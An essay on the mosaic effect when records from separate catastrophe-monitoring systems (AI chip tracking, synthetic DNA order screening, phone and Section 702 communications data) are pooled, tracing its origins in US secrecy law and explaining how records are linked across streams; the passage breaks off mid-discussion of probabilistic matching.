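# The mosaic effect in pooled data from separate catastrophe-monitoring systems

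## What the mosaic effect is and why it matters for divided monitoring

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of data that reveal little separately reveal something sensitive in combination. The term comes from American intelligence work and the secrecy law that grew up around it, and privacy lawyers have since borrowed it. The effect matters for plans to prevent catastrophes by surveillance because such plans often divide monitoring among narrow systems. One system might track AI chips, another screen orders for synthetic DNA, and another monitor records of who contacts whom. Anyone who combines these systems' records may learn much more than any one of them reveals.

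Suppose a registry of AI chips lists a rack of processors that arrived in a laboratory worker's building in March. A company that makes DNA to order has a record that she bought fragments of a flu virus in April, and that the order passed its safety screening. Her phone company's log shows that she called the same two numbers on the evening of each delivery, and that on Thursdays her phone connects through a mast beside a hospital. Each record is unremarkable on its own, because institutes buy processors, virologists order fragments of virus, and most people make calls in the evening. An analyst who combines all three can infer that she is probably using AI to design something against flu, that the two numbers probably belong to colleagues on the project, and that she goes to the hospital every week. The hospital visits may be part of the project, or she may be ill. The analyst can't tell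 which and may guess wrong, and the people who approved the chip registry never meant to raise questions about her health.

A monitoring stream is the flow of records that one monitoring system collects, such as chip locations or DNA orders. The system's mandate is the legal or institutional permission that sets what it may collect and for what purpose. The phone log consists of metadata, which is data about a communication (who, when, where) without its content. Pooling means making records from several streams searchable together, either in one database or through linked queries that leave each database where it is. Linkage means deciding that records in different datasets concern the same person or organization. Pooling alone does not establish that the buyer of the DNA and the owner of the phone are the same woman. Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one purpose may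 not be used for an incompatible one. If this rule had applied to the DNA company's note and been followed, the analyst would never have seen the note.

### Origins in secrecy law

American judges took up the idea in disputes over what the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could keep secret. Victor Marchetti, once executive assistant to the agency's deputy director, resigned in 1969 and began writing a novel, magazine articles and a book outline about intelligence. The government sued to hold him to the secrecy agreement he had signed, and won most of what it wanted in the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti* (1972). Chief Judge Haynsworth argued that judges should not review whether a document deserves its classification, for the practical reason that the significance of one item may depend on knowing many others. A detail that looks trivial to an outsider such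 as a judge may matter greatly to someone who can see the whole scene. Judge Craven agreed with the result but would have allowed review, presuming the classification reasonable unless a challenger could prove it arbitrary.

The image of a mosaic appears in the D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the interception of their international messages by the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications. They wanted the government to admit or deny that the NSA had acquired those messages. The court refused to require an answer, reasoning that the answers could reveal more when combined with other information. If a foreign government that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs learned whose messages the NSA had acquired and whose it had missed, it could compare the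 circuits the two groups had used and infer which ones the agency was monitoring.

*Halkin* also offers a small example of separate agencies feeding information into one place. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Secret Service, the CIA, the federal narcotics bureau and the military intelligence services each supplied names for the NSA's watchlists in connection with their own responsibilities. Over time the lists included about 1,200 Americans, and the NSA sent some 2,000 reports back to the agencies that had asked. The plaintiffs complained about coordinated surveillance, but lost because the court accepted an argument about the dangers of combining information.

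The U.S. Supreme Court endorsed the reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions behind MKULTRA, a CIA program of research into brainwashing and interrogation. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names because the researchers were intelligence sources. It also let the agency withhold the names of institutions, because somebody who knew the project could often deduce the researcher from the institution. The agency had already disclosed many of the 80 institutions where MKULTRA work took place, but the Court did not think this obliged the agency to name the rest. The Court added that the director of the CIA deserves great deference because he knows "the whole picture" and judges do not, and that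 a foreign service could learn something merely from an explanation of why an item must stay secret.

All of these rulings rest on what an adversary could plausibly infer, but the FBI ran a test. In 1982 its director, William Webster, published an article describing the test, which the bureau called Operation Mosaic, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Ryan Noah Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019). Webster argued that a requester could combine harmless-looking FOIA releases with records released at other times, or with personal knowledge, and so expose a source or an investigation. He thought the impact was perhaps greatest in the bureau's work on organized crime and foreign counterintelligence.

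It is hard to give this test much weight because outsiders can't check its results. In *Operation Mosaic*, a public request for the FBI's files on the test, Gradecki (2016) wrote that the bureau had never released any details or results. The FBI replied that it had no responsive documents. Ryan Shapiro, a researcher, asked for similar files. An internal FBI list marked 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive to his search for "mosaic study", but the bureau then told him that none met his request, saying some were irrelevant and others had been destroyed. The appeals court found this explanation inadequate and sent the case back. An outsider therefore can't say how many documents the testers used, how often they identified an informant, or how often they confidently picked the wrong person, which is the number of most interest to anyone thinking about surveillance.

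The legal scholar David Pozen, then a law student, traced this history in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He judged the theory "essentially valid" because pieces of information can reveal more together than separately. But he objected to its use in court, which had become more aggressive after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argued that agencies were applying the theory in ways that no evidence could prove wrong and that invited abuse and overreach, and he wanted judges to examine their claims more closely.

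The charge seems fair, because an agency has to assert that some unnamed adversary may hold unknown other pieces which, together with the document, would reveal something the agency can't describe. A judge can't test that claim, and after *Sims* the agency may even answer a request for a fuller explanation by saying that the explanation is itself a piece of the mosaic. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* describes a case that goes further. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, allowed the government to close immigration hearings for people detained after September 11. It reasoned that what came out at the hearings could help terrorists, and that what did not come out could also help them by showing what investigators had yet to discover. On that reasoning, both the presence and the absence of a fact count in favor of secrecy, and it is hard to see what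 could count against it.

### One fact, opposite uses

In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) writes that the mosaic theory is uncontroversial as a statement about the world. Problems arise when people use it to justify an action.

Governments have mostly used the mosaic effect to justify withholding documents, on the grounds that a foreign analyst could piece together a secret from scattered facts. Opponents of the NSA's bulk collection of phone metadata applied the same reasoning to the government. They argued that a domestic agency could piece together a person's private life in the same way, so the collection was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The Just Security essay argues that if the government's rationale for secrecy is correct, its own bulk collection raises serious privacy concerns.

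*Arieff v. Department of the Navy* (1982) was an early crossover between these uses. A district court let the Navy withhold the total quantities of prescription drugs dispensed through the office of Congress's physician. The printouts named no patients, but the court reasoned that a reader who knew what each drug treats could still learn intimate details of patients' medical care. The government was again withholding records, this time to protect patients rather than spies. The ruling is weak authority because it was under appeal when the Justice Department summarized it, but it is a good illustration that the mechanism depends little on whose secret is at stake.

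Governments also use the idea to gather more information. In *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*, Pallitto (2012) found that the government used it both to keep information from the public and to build up its own picture, including in its efforts to defeat court challenges by detainees in the "war on terror". The second use bears directly on monitoring, because if fragments matter only in combination, an agency can always argue that it needs the other agencies' fragments.

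Pozen's criticism applies more strongly to secrecy cases than to surveillance cases. In a secrecy case, the feared observer is a foreign intelligence service, and nobody in the courtroom knows what it already holds. When the observer is the government, as in a surveillance case, an auditor with access can list what it holds, join the records, and count how many people the joined records single out. The auditor can therefore test a claim that three data streams together expose somebody, and that claim shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt that courts gave the CIA.

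### Why divide the watching

Calls for monitoring on this scale rest partly on arguments like the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines the discovery of an easy way to cause mass destruction using materials available everywhere. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the penalty, which in a world of eight billion means more than 8,000 people whom deterrence would not stop. Restricting access to materials and instruments works well against some threats, but not against one whose ingredients are glass, metal and batteries. Stopping that kind of threat would require preventive policing good enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing. In his intensive version, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and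 officers review whatever looks suspicious. Bostrom acknowledges that he barely discusses the downsides. The tag has privacy protections, such as an option to redact faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. The mosaic effect erodes this kind of protection, because redacting a person's name protects her only as long as the rest of the feed doesn't identify her.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel explores a similar idea, prompted by a different worry, in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). He considers deliberately creating an AI with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers to prevent the singularity (roughly, the arrival of AI vastly smarter than people), or to delay it until humanity knows how to bring it about well. A summary on the Alignment Forum describes this AI as connected to a global surveillance network and in control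 of humanity's robots. The safeguards listed in GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* include a readiness to reinterpret its goals when humans prompt it and a requirement to hand control to another AI at a set time. These safeguards limit the AI's goals and its time in power, but not how much it can observe. The same page reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making such an AI safe would require solving most of the problems of making a friendly AI. Goertzel concedes that the scheme carries risks but thinks it may be necessary.

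Both of these describe a single, very capable watcher, and neither argues for dividing the monitoring. Division is attractive largely as a reaction to that single watcher. People who want to guard against catastrophes without living under the panopticon can monitor only the few points that a dangerous project has to pass through. Advanced chips and DNA synthesis are two candidates, and Bostrom himself names DNA synthesis machines as an enabling technology that people should think twice before accelerating. A system that monitors one such point needs little information about anybody, so a thief or corrupt official who got into it would learn little. Legislators may also find it easier to approve than a general power to look. Intelligence agencies divide their own secrets into compartments, open only to people specifically admitted, for related reasons. This approach can only catch dangers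 that pass through a monitored point, so it would miss a weapon made from common materials, such as the glass and batteries in Bostrom's example.

It also depends on an assumption, which is that narrow mandates add up to narrow surveillance. This can be put a little more exactly. Write $I(R)$ for everything a competent analyst could infer about a person from a set of records $R$, and let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be the chip, DNA and communications streams. A legislature that approves the three systems one at a time considers $I(A)$, then $I(B)$, then $I(C)$, and finds each tolerable. If the assumption is right, pooling adds nothing new:

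$$I(A \cup B \cup C) = I(A) \cup I(B) \cup I(C)$$

The mosaic effect is the claim that the left side is larger, sometimes much larger. The biologist's project is in $I(A \cup B \cup C)$ but in none of the three sets on the right. Nobody exceeded a mandate in collecting the records, yet the government can learn what she is working on without anyone having decided that it should. The assumption can still hold in practice if separation prevents anyone from holding all three streams at once. The questions are therefore how much larger the left side is and whether the streams stay separate.

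Any answer for these particular streams has to be a projection, because no institution is publicly known to pool chip locations, DNA orders and communications metadata, though one could be doing so secretly. Of the proposals above, Bostrom's panopticon uses worn cameras and microphones rather than joined records, and Goertzel's global network would presumably take in everything, leaving no separate streams to join. The evidence therefore comes from analogous cases involving intelligence agencies, police forces and government databases, and from privacy researchers who have joined datasets to see whom they could identify. These cases could overstate or understate how easily the pooled records would identify people. Chip and DNA records mostly concern organizations, which may hide the individuals inside them. But few organizations buy both advanced chips and synthetic DNA, and in a small laboratory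 the records may fit only one person.

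## What chip tracking, DNA order screening and communications metadata each record

How much the three streams reveal together depends on what each one holds and whom it covers. All three systems had a record of the biologist in the opening example, but under the American rules of late 2026, probably only one of them would. The chip-tracking bill before Congress covers chips that go abroad, the new DNA policy covers buyers who take federal research money, and Section 702, a surveillance authority now under debate in Congress, targets foreigners outside the United States. American rules dominate the subject because American firms design most advanced AI chips and the phone-records program outsiders know most about was the NSA's.

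### AI chips

An AI chip is usually first officially recorded when it crosses a border. An American exporter must file an electronic form with the government for most shipments worth more than $2,500, and for any that need an export license. The form gives the exporter's name, address and tax number, the buyer's name and address, any firm that takes delivery on the way, and the classification, quantity, value, port and date. The exporter must also keep its own papers for five years. Customs officers and the Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules, can consult the filings, but the public can't unless the department decides that the national interest requires it. A sale inside the United States requires no filing and appears only as an invoice in the seller's accounts, so the government would have no routine record of the rack in the biologist's building.

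An export filing records a declared destination, which may be false. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3, 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the United States "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

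One way to do this relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built into the hardware, and sends it back. The server times the round trip. A signal in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 km per second, and it has to cover the distance between server and chip twice, so if $v$ is the speed and $t$ the time for the round trip, the distance $d$ can be no more than

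$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2} = \frac{200{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times 0.010 \text{ s}}{2} = 1{,}000 \text{ km}$$

for a reply that takes 10 milliseconds.

The reply time sets only a maximum distance. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply therefore proves very little, because the chip might be on another continent or nearby on a bad connection. Real networks also add delay, since cables bend and equipment takes time to pass signals along, so a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is probably a good deal closer than 1,000 km.

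Suppose the server is in Singapore and a chip replies in 10 milliseconds. At the speed of signals in optical fiber, the chip must be inside a circle with a radius of 1,000 km, which covers about three million square kilometers and includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta. The chip can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away, because a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. Nor can it be anywhere on the Chinese mainland. Some routes run partly over microwave or satellite links, where signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second. A cautious verifier would use that speed, which widens the circle to 1,500 km but still excludes Hainan. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, since the chip must be inside every circle.

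The signature matters as much as the timing, because without it an ordinary computer in Singapore could reply in place of a chip that had gone somewhere else. The method is therefore only as reliable as the protection of the signing key.

Each check records the chip's identification number, the time, the delay, the server that sent the request and the network address that replied. The record doesn't name anyone, and a 1,000 km circle is of little use for finding a person. An analyst would go back to the export filing to find out whose chip it was.

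In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that had a location feature but mainly helped customers track their own chips' power use, temperature and errors. On November 30, 2026, as Faisal reported, the company said that neoclouds (firms whose main business is renting out AI chips) operating abroad would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can keep track of processors so that the American government can audit them. If the compulsory software also collects the operating data that the optional software did, it records more than is needed to enforce an anti-smuggling rule. An auditor needs only a few numbers to confirm that a chip is in Malaysia. A log of how hard the chip worked each night would also show something about the operator's business.

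The Chip Security Act, which may soon become law, would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify where exported advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations, and signals from the chips themselves as the options. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) reads the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 as leaving the choice to the department. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise but quotes the text, which gives the department up to a year after enactment to act and covers chips sent to a foreign country or moved within one. Rehman's main complaint is that the inspections need only be "periodic", which would let an operator who knows the date move incriminating equipment out first.

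The data from chip tracking would depend largely on which method the department chose. Inspections would produce a list of serial numbers for one building on one day, while an attestation would provide only the company's own statement. Signals from the chips would produce a continuing log, the only one of the three records that looks much like surveillance.

People disagree about whether the signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this to reporters. Its decision a few weeks later to require some customers to use tracking software makes Foster's account easier to believe.

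The act was not yet law in early December 2026. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed the news that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed the chip measures. Faisal described his endorsement as the last approval that backers needed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Two other bills would be attached with it, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The government now decides case by case whether to license sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation older, although Nvidia has stopped making those licensed sales.

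The AI Overwatch Act would also address Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely, in data centers outside China. A location check would not detect this, because the chip is where it should be. The relevant record is the cloud company's file on its customer. An executive order of January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and the department proposed a rule in January 2024. The rule would require companies to record each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and phone number, and the network addresses and times of the customer's connections. Companies would keep the file for two years after the account closed, and would tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The department had not made the rule final a year later, but cloud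 companies already collect much of this customer information for billing.

Private companies hold these customer files, which are the most personal part of the chip stream. Neither the customer files nor the location logs record what a chip computed, so a chip used to design a flu drug can produce the same entries as one used to write advertisements.

### Synthetic DNA orders

A DNA company's record of an order contains the sequence (the string of letters that the company is to make), the customer's name, delivery address and means of payment, the screening result, and the company's decision. Software screens the order by comparing the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Some companies use an outside screener, such as SecureDNA, which uses cryptography so that it never sees the sequence in readable form. If nothing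 matches, the company makes the DNA and ships it. Otherwise, staff check who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for that kind of laboratory, and then fill the order, refuse it or report it.

A DNA order record reveals more than a phone log because it includes the sequence. A phone log shows that two people spoke but not what they discussed. The sequence shows all or part of what the laboratory is trying to build, which may be a drug company's most valuable secret. It is therefore accurate to describe DNA screening as narrow in the number of people it affects, but not in how much its records contain.

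On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy to replace the United States' 2024 framework for screening DNA orders. Under the 2024 framework, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explained to suppliers, a company checked an order in windows of 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA), could choose its own software, and could exempt a listed sequence that posed no known risk. Under the new policy, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life science may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

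Fifty letters may sound like too few to identify anything. But there are four possible letters at each position, so the number of possible sequences of that length is

$$4^{50} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

and an exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. False alarms come mostly from biology, because harmless organisms share stretches of DNA with their dangerous relatives. Each false alarm also creates a record, in which an innocent laboratory's name appears beside a sequence of concern.

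The US health department recommended the same eight-year period in 2010 and based it on the statute of limitations for certain terrorism offenses, so its length has little to do with screening. The records are kept partly to help investigators work backward after an attack. This requires keeping harmless orders too, since nobody knows in advance which orders will matter.

The new policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. Apart from some limited offline use, these machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized. Previously, a laboratory that owned one could print a sequence without any outside company knowing. Now most jobs would send a request to a screener, leaving a trace outside the building.

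Each supplier keeps its own order records. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes a duty to report, but no central database that officials can search. Screeners must send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report concerns they can't resolve. The FBI can also demand a company's records during an investigation, as it can with other businesses. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, recommends that suppliers verify each recipient of a sequence of concern and that everyone involved keep records of transfers, so a laboratory that follows this advice when it passes a sample to a colleague will also hold a record of that colleague.

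Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside the policy. A supplier with customers inside and outside the policy may choose to screen them all, but no rule requires it to. Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier to the American market. A researcher who violates the current policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a reason to keep more thorough records than the policy requires, and to keep them longer.

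In October 2024 the British government published voluntary guidance asking suppliers to screen orders and check customers. The European Union controls exports of genetic material from certain pathogens, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory. The European Parliament and the member governments must adopt the act before it can take effect. Many large suppliers screen anyway, under a shared protocol from an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares the American rules with initiatives in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and expects American requirements to spread more through commerce than through diplomacy. Foreign suppliers that want American customers have a reason to meet American standards. If she is right, suppliers in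 many countries will hold similar files in similar formats, which would make the files easier to combine.

A single supplier rarely sees everything a customer buys. Laboratories use several companies for ordinary reasons, such as price, speed and what each company makes well. Because these companies compete and keep their orders confidential, someone evaluating an order at one of them can't see the customer's other purchases, which might make the order look more worrying or provide an innocent explanation for it. The mosaic effect therefore already matters within this one stream, where the people who want to combine the records are trying to prevent a catastrophe.

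Even a complete list of purchases would not show intent, because a vaccine maker and an attacker could order the same DNA fragment. Suppliers therefore check whether the customer is a legitimate scientist, which protects against strangers better than against insiders.

### Phone records under Section 215

Phone companies keep records of calls to bill for them. American rules require them to keep these records for toll calls for 18 months: the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call. A mobile phone company also knows which mast handled the call.

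From 2006 the NSA collected such records in bulk. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court, which mostly sits in secret, accepted that the records of practically every call were relevant, because analysts would need the whole collection to find the few connections that mattered. It renewed its orders about every 90 days, and the companies handed over new records daily. The public learned of the program in June 2013 from documents that NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave to journalists.

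An entry held the two phone numbers, the time and length of the call, codes for the handset and the SIM card, any calling-card number, and some routing data. The court's order excluded the content of calls and subscribers' names, addresses and financial details. The NSA did not receive the locations of mobile phones under this program. The biologist's Thursdays at the hospital would therefore have been in her phone company's log but not in the NSA's copy. Leaving out names gave people only limited protection, since anyone with a directory or a subpoena can turn a phone number into a name.

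The NSA kept the records for five years. An analyst could search them only by starting from a particular number, called the seed. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion, based on stated facts, that the seed was connected with certain terrorist groups. The NSA used only 288 seeds in 2012.

The small number of seeds gives a misleading picture of how many people the searches reached, because the agency followed contacts. The first hop from a seed takes in every number that it had called or that had called it. The second takes in those numbers' contacts, and the third takes in the contacts of those. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, illustrated this in 2014 by supposing that each number has 75 contacts that have not already turned up. The three hops then add up to

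$$75 + 75^2 + 75^3 = 75 + 5{,}625 + 421{,}875 = 427{,}575$$

phone numbers from a single seed. Almost all of them come from the last hop, and belong to strangers to the person under suspicion. With 288 seeds the total would be about 123 million.

The assumption of 75 new contacts is high, because people who know each other tend to know the same people, and the chains of different seeds would overlap. But a single airline or bank that everyone calls would connect thousands of strangers in one step, and analysts had to remove such numbers to get useful results. The exact total is therefore less informative than the growth from hop to hop, which shows how a seemingly strict rule that requires suspicion first and allows only a few hundred seeds can still let analysts see the records of a large part of a country. The results of approved searches also went into a second database, which analysts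 could search without showing suspicion again.

President Obama limited the searches to two hops in January 2014, which by the same arithmetic reduces the reach of one seed to 5,700 numbers. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Under its replacement, phone companies kept the records and gave the NSA those within two hops of an approved number. Even so, the agency received more than 534 million records in 2017 from orders that covered 40 targets. That figure counts calls and includes duplicates, so it can't be compared directly with the count of phone numbers above. In 2018 the NSA deleted everything it had received under the new system, because companies had been sending records the agency had no right to receive. It stopped using the system soon afterward, and the legal authority expired in March 2020.

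The records did not show who was holding a phone or what anybody said. A call to a suspect's number from an accomplice looks the same in the records as one from a cousin or a pizza shop. Analysts had to use other sources to tell them apart, which is one reason people who hold metadata tend to want more data. Whether any of this caught terrorists is disputed.

### Section 702 and its lapse

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), an agency picks a foreigner whom it reasonably believes to be outside the United States and gives an American communications company that person's email address or phone number. The company must then hand over messages and calls, including their content, so a monitoring plan that used Section 702 for its communications stream would collect much more than metadata. About once a year, the FISA court reviews a certification that sets out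 how the agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and search what they have collected. The court does not approve each target individually, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

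The collection includes messages and calls between Americans and targets. The FBI can then search the data for an American's communications without a warrant. It reported 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's office described the 2025 figure as "slightly increased", though it rose by about a third from the year before. The fall since 2022 suggests that the FBI had been doing many searches it could have done without, but it does not show how many of the remaining ones were necessary. The agencies' rules have generally allowed them to keep what they collect for about five years, with exceptions that lengthen or shorten that period.

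The authority lapsed on June 12, 2026. The Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that day that efforts to extend it temporarily had failed amid opposition from both parties. Collection continued because a transition rule keeps existing orders in force until they expire, and lawmakers have said that the court approved a one-year certification in March. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can run until March 17, 2027. The government had not published the court's order by December, although the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked it to in April. In the meantime, companies must still comply and remain protected from lawsuits over what they hand over.

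If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target once the certification expires. According to the Congressional Research Service, each application must include sworn facts supporting the belief that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies could not do that for anywhere near 350,000 people a year. The communications stream would shrink to a small fraction of its present size, and most of the people still in it would be there because a judge had considered them individually.

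Congress had not renewed Section 702 by early December. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported on November 20 that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, were pushing to renew it before the new Congress took office. The defense bill was one possible vehicle, as it was for the chip measures, but as of November 18 negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal. In a November 12 letter, more than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defense bill and asked for a warrant or other court order to be required before anyone searches for an American's private communications. One pending bill would extend Section 702 unchanged, and another would add a warrant requirement. Neither would do much for a foreign scientist, because the warrant requirement would protect only Americans.

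### Fields that appear in more than one stream

Under these rules, the person most likely to appear in all three streams would work at an institute outside the United States that imports American chips, has a share of a federal research grant, and attracts the interest of American intelligence. There can't be many such people, though they may be the ones the operators of a catastrophe-monitoring system would most want to examine. The bills before Congress would enlarge the group, mainly by extending DNA screening to privately funded buyers.

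Retention periods limit which records an analyst could join. DNA synthesis companies keep order records for at least eight years and exporters keep their papers for at least five, but a phone company may delete a call record after 18 months. An investigator who looked into the biologist's DNA order three years later might find that the phone company had deleted the records from that month. Most of these periods are minimums, however, so a company with cheap storage may keep everything.

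The Commerce Department and the chip companies hold most of the chip records, DNA suppliers hold the order records, and phone companies and intelligence agencies hold the communications records. Only the FBI has access to more than one of the three kinds of data, since it receives reports of flagged DNA orders and can search Section 702 data. There is no public evidence that it compares the two.

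Anyone who wanted to compare records across streams would start with the fields in this table. Where no rule requires a field, the entry lists what a company ordinarily needs to take an order and collect payment.

| Field | AI chips | DNA orders | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Exporter and foreign buyer in export filings; account holder in cloud customer files; none in location checks | Customer, and often the intended user | Subscriber in phone company files; none in the NSA's Section 215 records; often present in Section 702 messages |
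| Street address | Buyer's address in export filings; data center address in inspections | Delivery and billing addresses | Billing address in phone company files; none in the NSA's Section 215 records |
| Payment details | Invoice for the chips; card or bank account for cloud rental | Card or purchase order | Phone company's billing account; calling-card numbers in the Section 215 records |
| Network address | Address that answers a location check; addresses from which cloud customers connect | Address from which the customer orders online, if the supplier logs it | None in ordinary call records; often present in Section 702 data |
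| Phone number or email address | Contact details in cloud customer files | Contact details for the order | The main field in both kinds of record |
| Time | Export date, time of each location check, cloud login times | Dates of order and shipment | Start and length of each call; time of each message |

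## How records from separate streams are joined and what the joined record reveals

The three streams would rarely describe a person the same way. Suppose the biologist in the opening example is called Anna Weber. The DNA company might list her as "Dr. Anna K. Weber, Institute of Virology", the chip registry as "A Weber", and the phone log as a ten-digit number. Before analysts can learn anything from the combined records, they have to decide which ones are hers. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1940s, mostly for censuses and medical research, and their methods would work on monitoring records with little change.

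### Cleaning and exact matching

Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, divide the joining of records into four stages. An analyst first splits every record into the same fields and standardizes them, so that "Main St W." and "Main Street West" count as one street. The second stage, blocking, reduces the number of comparisons. A register of 40,000 people and another of 20,000 contain 800 million possible pairs, so the analyst compares only records that already agree on something, such as a region or a year of birth. If the analyst blocks on year of birth and a clerk has mistyped it, the software never compares that person's two records. In the third stage, the analyst decides which of the remaining pairs match. The last stage merges each matched pair into one record, which means choosing between two addresses if the sources disagree.

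The simplest way to join records is exact matching, which links two records if they agree on every shared field or on one field unique to a person. A phone number is nearly unique, and all three streams can include one, so an analyst with access to them could join many of the records with a single query.

Exact matching is unreliable when the data contain errors. The Statistical Society of Canada points out that one miscoded value can destroy a true link or create a false one. Georgia required voter registrations to match driver-licensing or Social Security records exactly, so a typing error, a variant spelling or an outdated record could put a registration on hold. Names alone are not enough to identify people reliably. Binette and Steorts report that the medical database MEDLINE once held 15,980 publications with a "J. Lee" among the authors. The voter file for Durham County, North Carolina,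 has two records for 31-year-old women with the same name and middle initial but different addresses, which could belong to two women or to one who moved.

### Probabilistic matching

Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), worked out how to weigh partial agreement. Every field gets two probabilities. The first, $m$, is the chance that the field agrees when both records really do belong to the same person. It is less than 1 because people move and clerks make mistakes. The second, $u$, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. The weight of an agreement is the logarithm of the ratio:

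$$w = \log_2 \frac{m}{u}$$

A disagreement gets the weight $\log_2 \frac{1-m}{1-u}$, which is normally negative, and a missing field gets zero. Agreement on sex adds at most 1, because half of all strangers agree on it. Britain's Ministry of Justice, which publishes the free linkage software Splink, puts the chance that two strangers share a date of birth at about 0.01% in a group whose ages span 30 years, so agreement on date of birth adds about 13. Rare values also count for more than common ones, so a shared surname is much better evidence if the name is Przybylski than if it is Smith.

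If the fields are independent, their weights simply add up. The analyst also needs a starting weight, because almost all pairs of records belong to different people. Suppose that 1,000 of the 800 million pairs are true matches. The odds for a random pair are then about 1 to 800,000, which gives a starting weight of −19.6. Here is the calculation for Weber's DNA order and chip registration, with invented probabilities:

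| Evidence | If same person | If different people | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | | | −19.6 |
| Surname agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 |
| First initial agrees | 0.95 | 0.06 | +4.0 |
| Postcode agrees | 0.80 | 0.0002 | +12.0 |
| Phone number differs | 0.40 | nearly 1 | −1.3 |
| Total | | | +4.9 |

A total of 4.9 means odds of about $2^{4.9}$, or 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. The differing phone numbers lower the total only slightly because many people give one company an office number and another a mobile. If her surname were ten times as common, the probability would drop to 75%. Real World Data Science's *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (2023) works through an example that comes out at 94%, but notes that most pairs are less ambiguous, with probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

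I would expect monitoring records to violate the independence assumption badly.

Colleagues at one institute share a postcode, a delivery address and perhaps a switchboard number, so records for two of them that match on one of these will tend to match on all three. Adding the three weights therefore counts their shared workplace three times.

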